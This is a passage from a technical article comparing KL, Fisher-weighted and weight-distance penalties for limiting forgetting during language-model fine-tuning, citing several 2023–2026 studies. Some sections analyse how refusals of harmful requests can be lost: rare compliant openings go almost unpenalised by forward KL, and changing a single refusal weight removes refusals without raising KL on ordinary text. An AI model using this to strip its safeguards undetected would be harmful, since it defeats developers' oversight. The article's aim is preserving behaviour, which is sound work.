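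The penalty brings the two models only a little closer. On sentiment classification, a strength of 10 cut the weight distance by 87% but the KL to the linearised model by only 20%. The remaining KL of 0.43 is large for a task with two classes, since moving a prediction from 50% to 90% gives a forward KL of 0.51. Part of the gap may arise because the linearised model has its own weights and may follow a different path through training. Even so, these results suggest that a short update is not enough reason to treat ordinary fine-tuning as linear.

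In reinforcement learning, weights and token log-probabilities can both change roughly linearly with the number of training steps. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied training on answers that a program can check. They fitted a straight line over training steps to each weight and to the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of responses. Across 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the typical R² was above 0.7. In supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, the R² for weights was more often around 0.4.

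If the weights and the log-probabilities both move steadily, the outputs change roughly in proportion to the distance moved along that path. This gives some support for using J at the reference weights, although an R² of 0.7 leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained. It is weaker evidence about other directions, and outputs can change at a steady rate even far outside the range where KL is quadratic. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, the weights still followed nearly straight lines, but accuracy on a mathematics competition dropped by about 30%.

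### Contexts the reference seldom reached

The Fisher matrix and forward KL both average over text that the reference model writes. This makes little difference for a small update, but a large one can lead the model into contexts that the reference almost never reached. Suppose the reference starts to comply with a harmful request in 0.1% of responses, and goes back to refusing in half of those. After training, the model starts to comply in 50% of responses, and goes back to refusing in only 1% of those.

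On its own, the change in what follows a compliant opening has a forward KL of 1.61 and a reverse KL of 0.64. Forward KL for the whole response weights this change by the reference's probability of a compliant opening, 0.001, so it adds only 0.0016. Reverse KL weights it by the new model's probability, 0.5, so it adds 0.32. The quadratic form also uses the reference's frequencies, and gives 0.0026. The new behaviour after a compliant opening therefore goes almost unpenalised unless we deliberately include such openings among the inputs.

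*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the next-token predictions of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The comparison used the trained models' own responses to competition mathematics problems. The version trained without a KL penalty had nearly the same next-token distribution as the base model at more than 83% of positions. For the other version, trained under tighter constraints, the figure was over 98%.

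At the remaining positions the changes could be large. The study used Jensen–Shannon divergence, and generally counted values above 0.1 as high. Moving a prediction from 50% to 90% gives a value of about 0.1, as does moving one from 1% to 30%. The quadratic form is 0.60 and reverse KL is 0.37 for the first change, compared with 0.07 and 0.78 for the second. So the quadratic form can be much higher or much lower than reverse KL for changes with about the same Jensen–Shannon divergence.

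An average over all tokens can hide this. If 5% of positions have a KL of 0.5 and the others have none, the mean is only 0.025 nats per token, which looks like a small update even though the approximation is unreliable at the positions that produce it. These positions also matter for behaviour. When the Qwen team replaced a small fraction of the tokens in the base model's responses with the trained model's choices as the base model wrote, performance progressively rose to the trained model's level. Training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible, but the version without a KL penalty sometimes overrode the base model's confident predictions.

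Because differences per token add up, the quadratic approximation breaks down sooner for whole responses than for single tokens. If we sample 16 responses from the reference and keep the one with the highest reward, the result has a KL of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats per response. The quadratic form is already unreliable at 1.8 nats, and according to Lambert, reinforcement learning with an algorithm like PPO typically reaches a much higher KL.

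### Recomputing the Fisher matrix

A Fisher matrix goes out of date as the weights change, but recomputing it at the current weights while still measuring δ from the reference can make the quadratic form overestimate the KL. In the example where a rare output's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5, recomputing increases the quadratic form from 0.024 to 5.96, well above the KL in either direction.

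The penalty affects training through its gradient. If we treat the recomputed matrix as a constant when differentiating, the gradient with respect to the log-odds is q(1 − q)u, where q is the current probability. In this example it is 1.73, compared with 0.007 for the original matrix. It is also exactly the gradient of reverse KL, and the two remain equal with many tokens, provided the logits are linear in the weights. Recomputing F at every step is therefore mostly a roundabout way to penalise reverse KL. Both methods require inputs throughout training, and computing the KL directly is simpler.

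The recomputed Fisher penalty is also less accurate when the logits aren't linear in the weights. For log-odds of ab near the origin, it gives (ab)²/2 instead of (ab)²/8, and its gradient with the matrix held fixed is twice that of reverse KL. Recomputing also doesn't help at the first step, because the matrix is zero at the origin.

Updating the matrix less often saves computation, but requires deciding how long each matrix stays usable. For models with linear log-odds, Bach's analysis shows that the second derivatives change by at most a factor of e^R. With a range R of 0.28, the change is at most 32%, but with a range of 1, some sensitivities may already be 2.7 times too high or too low. Yang and colleagues found that the Fisher entries kept much the same ranking after about 1,000 factual edits. This suggests that mostly the same weights still matter most, but the ranking could stay the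 same even if the entries grew a hundredfold.

### Why a limit on each step does not anchor the model

Trust-region methods handle the problem by taking steps small enough for the approximation to hold. The best-known is trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015. At each step, it looks for the largest expected gain in reward within a fixed KL of the current policy. It uses the Fisher matrix at the current weights to choose the step's direction and length, then measures the actual KL and shortens the step if necessary.

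This controls each update well but, like any penalty toward the previous step, it does not limit the total. If each of 100 steps has a KL of 0.0001 from the previous policy and they all point the same way, the quadratic form gives

100² · 0.0001 = 1

The KLs of the separate steps add up to only 0.01, so a log of per-step KL would greatly understate how far the run moved from the reference.

The total KL depends on how the step length adapts. If a two-outcome prediction starts at 50% and every step is as long as the first, the probability reaches 94.4%, with a forward KL from the reference of 0.78 and a reverse KL of 0.48. A trust region allows longer steps in the logits as the prediction becomes more certain, because the same change in logits then changes the probabilities less. After 100 such steps, the probability is 99.4%, with a forward KL of 1.86 and a reverse KL of 0.66.

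If the steps instead pointed in unrelated directions, the total would be about 0.01. Real training lies somewhere between the two. Let ρ be the average cosine similarity between pairs of steps, measured using the Fisher matrix. The quadratic estimate after 100 steps is then

0.0001 · (100 + 9,900ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, the total is already about 0.11, eleven times what unrelated steps would give.

The straight paths that Wang and colleagues observed suggest that steps in reinforcement learning do share a direction. They argue that the noise in individual updates largely cancels over many steps, leaving a steady drift toward patterns that often lead to correct answers. They matched ordinary reinforcement learning with a 6.1× speedup by extending the line through earlier checkpoints and returning to real training from time to time. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) also extrapolates models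 along simple trajectories, in which a single rank-1 pattern dominates the change to a weight matrix. If later models are this predictable from earlier ones, it would be unwise to assume that small steps will cancel out.

Centring the region on the fixed reference prevents this drift, but occasionally resetting the reference brings it back on a larger scale. Ten stages that move the weights in the same direction, each ending at a KL of 0.01 from its own starting point, can also add up to a KL of about 1 from the original reference.

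### Adding a small weight penalty to KL

Another remedy is to penalise output KL on the inputs we care about and add a weak uniform penalty toward θ0. The KL term needs no approximation, even for large shifts and rare outputs. The weight penalty constrains weights whose effects don't show up on those inputs, such as the weights of a ReLU unit that is off on all of them but could switch on elsewhere.

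The weight penalty also helps where reverse KL levels off. After the log-odds shift by 8 from even odds, the gradient of reverse KL is only 0.0027. Further shifts add almost nothing to the KL, even though they might have large effects on other inputs. If the log-odds are themselves a weight, an L2 penalty with α = 0.01 has a gradient of 0.08 at the same point, about 30 times larger.

A constant pull toward the starting weights also limits total drift. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove that, for squared loss and a model whose outputs are not too sensitive to its weights, the pull keeps the weight distance below a bound inversely proportional to the penalty's strength, however long training lasts. Without the pull, their bound grows in proportion to training time. In their experiments, penalty strengths of up to 10 had little effect on accuracy.

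A small weight penalty can't replace the KL term, though, because it barely penalises a short move in a sensitive direction. The KL term's inputs must therefore still include prompts on which the rare behaviour could return. The experiments with Anchored Weight Decay, L2-SP and output KL tested the penalties separately, so the case for combining them rests more on calculations like these than on measured results.

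## Which distance predicts whether old behaviour survives

A developer can't test every old ability after every training run, so a single number that estimates how much a model has forgotten would be useful. To find one, researchers train many models, measure several distances between each model and its reference, and check which distance best tracks the loss of old abilities. Output KL did best in the most direct comparison, but it did less well across a wider range of language models.

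### Nine distances in a small network

Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of runs trained to convergence, which would take too much compute with language models. They instead used a three-layer network that classifies images of clothing and handwritten digits. For digits, any label of the right parity counts as correct, so the network can label a 4 with any even digit. Many output distributions therefore solve the task perfectly, much as many different texts can answer the same question. The researchers pretrained the network on 500 images of each kind, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and measured forgetting on clothing.

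They fine-tuned it in five ways. Two used reinforcement learning, one with a KL penalty and one without, and three used supervised training with different labels. They ran each method with 60 combinations of learning rate, schedule and training length, and saved snapshots during training, which gave about 500 models per method. For each distance, they fitted forgetting as a quadratic function of that distance. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the fitted curve accounts for.

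| Distance from the reference | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 weight change | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| L1 weight change | 0.34 |
| L2 change in activations | 0.55 |
| L1 change in activations | 0.52 |

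The table does not include the L2 weight distance, which the uniform penalty uses. It does include L1, which adds up the absolute changes, and the spectral norm, which measures the most that the change to a weight matrix can stretch any input vector. Neither can stand in for the L2 distance, so their low scores are only indirect evidence against it.

The comparison between KL and the Fisher-weighted distance is also uneven, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on inputs from the new task but computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the previous task. The Fisher distance did much worse, even though one might expect inputs from the previous task to favour it, since forgetting concerns that task too. The updates may have been too large for the quadratic approximation to be accurate. The network, pretrained on only 500 clothing images, may also have been almost certain about many of them,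 in which case the Fisher entries would be close to zero and the distance would stay small even for large changes. Computing both distances on both sets of inputs would separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the inputs.

A gap of only 0.03 between forward and reverse KL in one toy problem is a weak reason to prefer forward KL, especially as Shenfeld and colleagues' theory concerns reverse KL. They prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to whichever perfectly accurate policy has the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy.

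Their best evidence comes from changing the labels. Suppose the reference gives an image of a 4 a probability of 0.16 for each even label and 0.04 for each odd one. Training the model to always answer 0 gives a reverse KL of log(1/0.16), or 1.83. The "oracle" labels instead follow the reference's own probabilities, rescaled so that the even labels sum to 1. Each even label gets 0.2, and the reverse KL is 0.22. Both targets are perfectly accurate, but supervised training on oracle labels forgot less than any other method, including reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

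So the distribution a model learns matters, whichever algorithm trains it. But labels close to the reference's predictions also produce smaller gradients, and probably smaller weight changes, so the oracle experiment can't show that KL causes forgetting independently of weight changes.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, the quadratic fit between KL and forgetting had an R² of 0.71. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. They don't know why a larger KL on the new task should damage unrelated abilities, and they leave open whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

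### A weaker correlation across tasks and models

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the relationship on Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks. Supervised training used correct answers from either the initial model or a larger Llama model. Reinforcement learning used GRPO. The table gives the drop in percentage points and the forward KL from the initial model, estimated from 100 examples.

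| Model and training task | Own answers: drop | KL | Larger model's answers: drop | KL | GRPO: drop | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 6.9 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 61.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, knowledge | 34.6 | 39.3 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic | 25.3 | 796.7 | 24.2 | 1254.7 | −0.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 | 47.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
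| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 | 896.1 | 29.5 | 846.6 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

The correlation between KL and the drop is 0.52, or 0.27 when squared. That is far below the 0.71 from Shenfeld and colleagues, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because theirs comes from a fitted curve and a correlation measures a straight-line relationship.

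Much of the difference probably comes from pooling the tasks. KL is far larger for arithmetic than for the other two tasks, presumably because it is summed over whole responses and the arithmetic responses are long or change format. One Qwen model lost 14 points with a KL of 3.0, while a Llama model trained on arithmetic lost nothing with a KL of 70.6. Within each training task, the correlation is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both knowledge and arithmetic. Each correlation rests on only six results, but they suggest that KL is a better predictor within a task than between tasks.

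Even within a task, KL mostly separates GRPO from supervised training. The version with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six comparisons between the two kinds of supervised training. On this small sample, a developer using KL to choose between two supervised runs would have done no better than chance.

The theory in RL's Razor does not easily explain the runs on the model's own answers. Keeping only the correct answers from the initial model gives samples from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to it in reverse KL, which is nearly the oracle of the digit experiment. Yet Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points after training on such answers for the knowledge task. Its KL was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO, so training evidently moved the model well beyond the distribution its data came from. With at most five answers per question and two passes through them, the model could easily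 have become too confident in those answers. Training towards a target close to the reference therefore doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to the reference.

Generating fresh answers from the current model at the start of each pass greatly reduced this forgetting. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning forgets little mainly because it keeps training on the model's current outputs. In a simulation with bell-shaped distributions, however, reinforcement learning also began to forget once the new target was far from anything the initial model produced.

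Their measure of forgetting includes two sets of safety prompts, but the reported drop is an average over all the other tasks, so it doesn't show whether KL predicts a loss of refusals as well as it predicts, say, a loss of mathematical ability.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines attention heads in the same Qwen 3B model that Shenfeld and colleagues used. It argues that output KL doesn't fully predict forgetting, and that reinforcement learning also preserves more of the model's internal circuits. But the model in that study learned the new task more slowly with reinforcement learning, so it may have preserved some of those circuits simply because it had learned less.

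In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained four chat models on news-style or biomedical documents. The abilities that had improved most between the pretrained and chat versions, such as following instructions and solving mathematics problems, declined most, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the earlier improvement and the later drop. A measure that gives one number for a whole model can't show which abilities are at risk. If refusals behave like other abilities acquired late in training, they may be more fragile than the average benchmark score suggests.

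### Weight distance across training algorithms

Plain weight distance does appear in work on evolution strategies. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles and tested it on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark. Puzzle accuracy levelled off after about 200 iterations of evolution strategies, but the weights kept moving away from the reference and HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, which moved the weights far less, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady.

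In this experiment, the algorithm that moved the weights further also caused more forgetting, and forgetting increased with weight distance within a run. But with Schweighofer and colleagues' uniform anchor, forgetting nearly vanished even though the weights still moved much further than under GRPO. A distance that would suggest forgetting under one algorithm can therefore be harmless under another.

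The same work suggests that evolution strategies forget more than GRPO partly because they change nearly every weight, whereas GRPO changed about 95% of weights by less than 0.000001. Shenfeld and colleagues traced similarly sparse updates in their own runs to storing the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Near 0.02, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than half that gap is lost to rounding. With 32-bit weights, the models performed identically and the updates were no longer sparse. The fraction of weights that change is therefore a doubtful explanation for why reinforcement learning forgets less.

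### A predictor is not necessarily a good penalty

Even if KL on the new task predicted forgetting perfectly, penalising it might be a poor way to prevent forgetting, because the two could have a common cause. Training on the model's current outputs seems to keep both low. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO, and the trade-off between learning and forgetting hardly changed, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. This result is compatible with KL being a good predictor, because a penalty would have little effect if reinforcement learning already keeps KL low.

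KL on the new task also includes the change we want. If the reference answers correctly 20% of the time, any policy that always answers correctly has a reverse KL of at least log 5, or 1.61 nats per response. Once there is no always-correct policy closer to the reference, a KL penalty on those inputs opposes learning the task. KL on old inputs has no such minimum, as long as the new task doesn't require different answers there.

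A correlation can also disappear once training optimises against it. Across ordinary runs, a large change on one set of inputs often goes with a large change on others, because both depend on the amount of training. Under a penalty, training may instead change weights that have little effect on the penalised inputs. The earlier refusal weight c is the extreme case, since changing it removes the refusals with no KL on ordinary text.

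Conversely, a distance that predicts forgetting poorly can make a good penalty. Changes in activations had an R² of only about 0.55 in the digit experiment, yet LDIFS, which penalises such changes, caused the least forgetting in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments. A penalty only has to steer one training run toward a solution that forgets less. It can do that even if the same distance corresponds to different amounts of forgetting in different runs, which would make the distance unreliable for ranking models that may come from quite different training methods.

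Direct tests of KL penalties have given mixed results. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning damaged instruction following, mathematics and coding about as much with a KL penalty as without one. Their own method uses KL as the main objective instead. A frozen copy of the model predicts a sentence given the preceding part of the document, and the model in training learns to match those predictions without it. With one 7-billion-weight model, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores by nearly 15 points on instruction following and over 25 on mathematics. With their method, both scores fell by less than 5 points and the model learned more from the documents.

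By contrast, *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a weak KL penalty substantially reduced forgetting in low-rank adaptation and led to slightly better learning than ordinary fine-tuning. Adding replay, in which the model also trains on data meant to resemble its earlier training data, worked better still. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the combination learned the new task as well as ordinary fine-tuning and cut forgetting more than sevenfold on average.

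*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Penalising forward KL on replayed text gave the least forgetting, whether the text was real or generated by the model before fine-tuning. Ordinary next-token training on the same text was only slightly worse. Here the choice of inputs seems to have mattered more than the choice between KL and the ordinary loss.

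This may explain some of the disagreement, since a KL penalty on new documents constrains old abilities only indirectly. The strength of the penalty probably matters too. *Forgetting in Language Models* used a coefficient of 10, although coefficients from different papers are hard to compare. However, Kaczér and colleagues found in their work on emergent misalignment that a KL penalty on the new task's training data can sometimes protect distant behaviour.

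Finding the better penalty would require training the same model on the same task with each one, tuning their strengths, and comparing forgetting at equal performance on the new task. Kaplan and colleagues ran something close to this comparison on factual knowledge, and the KL penalty protected old facts much better than the weight-space methods did. That result is more direct evidence for choosing a penalty than any of the correlations.

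### The alignment tax and model averaging

An earlier comparison covered more penalties, and a method without any penalty did best. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied the "alignment tax", the loss of earlier abilities when developers train a model on human preferences. They first trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, to follow instructions. Then they repeatedly generated 32 responses to each prompt and trained the model on the one that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily declined, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

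Lin and colleagues tried early stopping, L1 and L2 penalties on weight distance, low-rank adaptation, and a distillation penalty on the squared difference between the two models' outputs. All of them reduced the tax, and all of them also reduced the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after preference training gave a better trade-off than nearly all of these. For a fraction τ between 0 and 1, the averaged model has weights

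θ0 + τδ

where δ is the whole update from ordinary training. Lin and colleagues tested a KL penalty separately, using PPO with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger coefficient preserved more of the old abilities, but averaging again gave a better trade-off.

Replaying pretraining data beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on the other two kinds of task. Even when it was four times the size of the preference data, the replayed text covered only a tiny part of the pretraining data.

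Some of averaging's advantage may be practical. After one training run, researchers can try any number of values of τ without retraining, whereas each new penalty strength needs another run. Lin and colleagues tried five strengths for each weight penalty and three for KL and distillation. PPO tended to collapse at KL coefficients below 0.05, so they couldn't explore weaker KL penalties.

The result shows that a simple operation on weights can preserve old abilities well, but it isn't evidence for penalising Euclidean distance over Fisher-weighted distance, or the reverse. Averaging shortens the update without changing its direction, so it reduces both distances by the same factor. For example, halving the update divides both its squared length and the Fisher-weighted quadratic form by four.

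A uniform penalty generally changes the direction of the update. With α = 0.1 in the earlier shrinkage formula, the penalty keeps 99% of the update where the task loss has curvature 10, but only 1% where the curvature is 0.001. Averaging with τ = 0.5 keeps half of the update in both cases.

For a quadratic task loss, we can work out which penalty averaging corresponds to. Let θ* be the minimum of the task loss and H its Hessian. If the penalty is (κ/2)δᵀHδ, the gradients cancel when

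H(θ − θ*) + κH(θ − θ0) = 0

which gives θ = θ0 + (θ* − θ0)/(1 + κ). This is the averaged model with τ = 1/(1 + κ). Averaging is therefore equivalent to a penalty weighted by the new task's own curvature. If the model fits the new data well, H is close to the Fisher matrix on the new task's inputs, so for small updates the penalty is close to a KL penalty on those inputs. On this approximation, averaging is closer to penalising the quantity that Shenfeld and colleagues found most predictive than to penalising weight distance.

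Averaging and the uniform penalty give the same result when the new task's loss is equally curved in every direction, as it was in the earlier comparison of penalties on the two-weight model. Averaging would do worse there than weighting the penalty by the old task's Fisher matrix, because averaging uses no information about which directions the old behaviour depends on.

Real networks aren't quadratic, and averaging two models' weights can fail even when their outputs are identical. ReLU units with input and output weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but their midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), gives outputs about three times as large. Fine-tuning from a shared starting point makes such large rescalings unlikely, which is probably one reason averaging works as well as it does.

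Averaging also seems to do more than shorten the update. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the third of the layers nearest the input, both the reward and the old abilities improved, whereas merely pulling the model back toward its reference would normally reduce the reward somewhat. They suggest that the two models rely on partly different low-level features, and that combining both sets is more reliable than using either alone.

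This led them to use a separate fraction for each third of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, a larger chat model, this raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 8.1% to 9.3%, and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. They recommend an average τ of 0.2, which by their formula keeps only a fifth of the update. Either most of the update was unnecessary for the reward, or they defined the fraction the other way round in those experiments.
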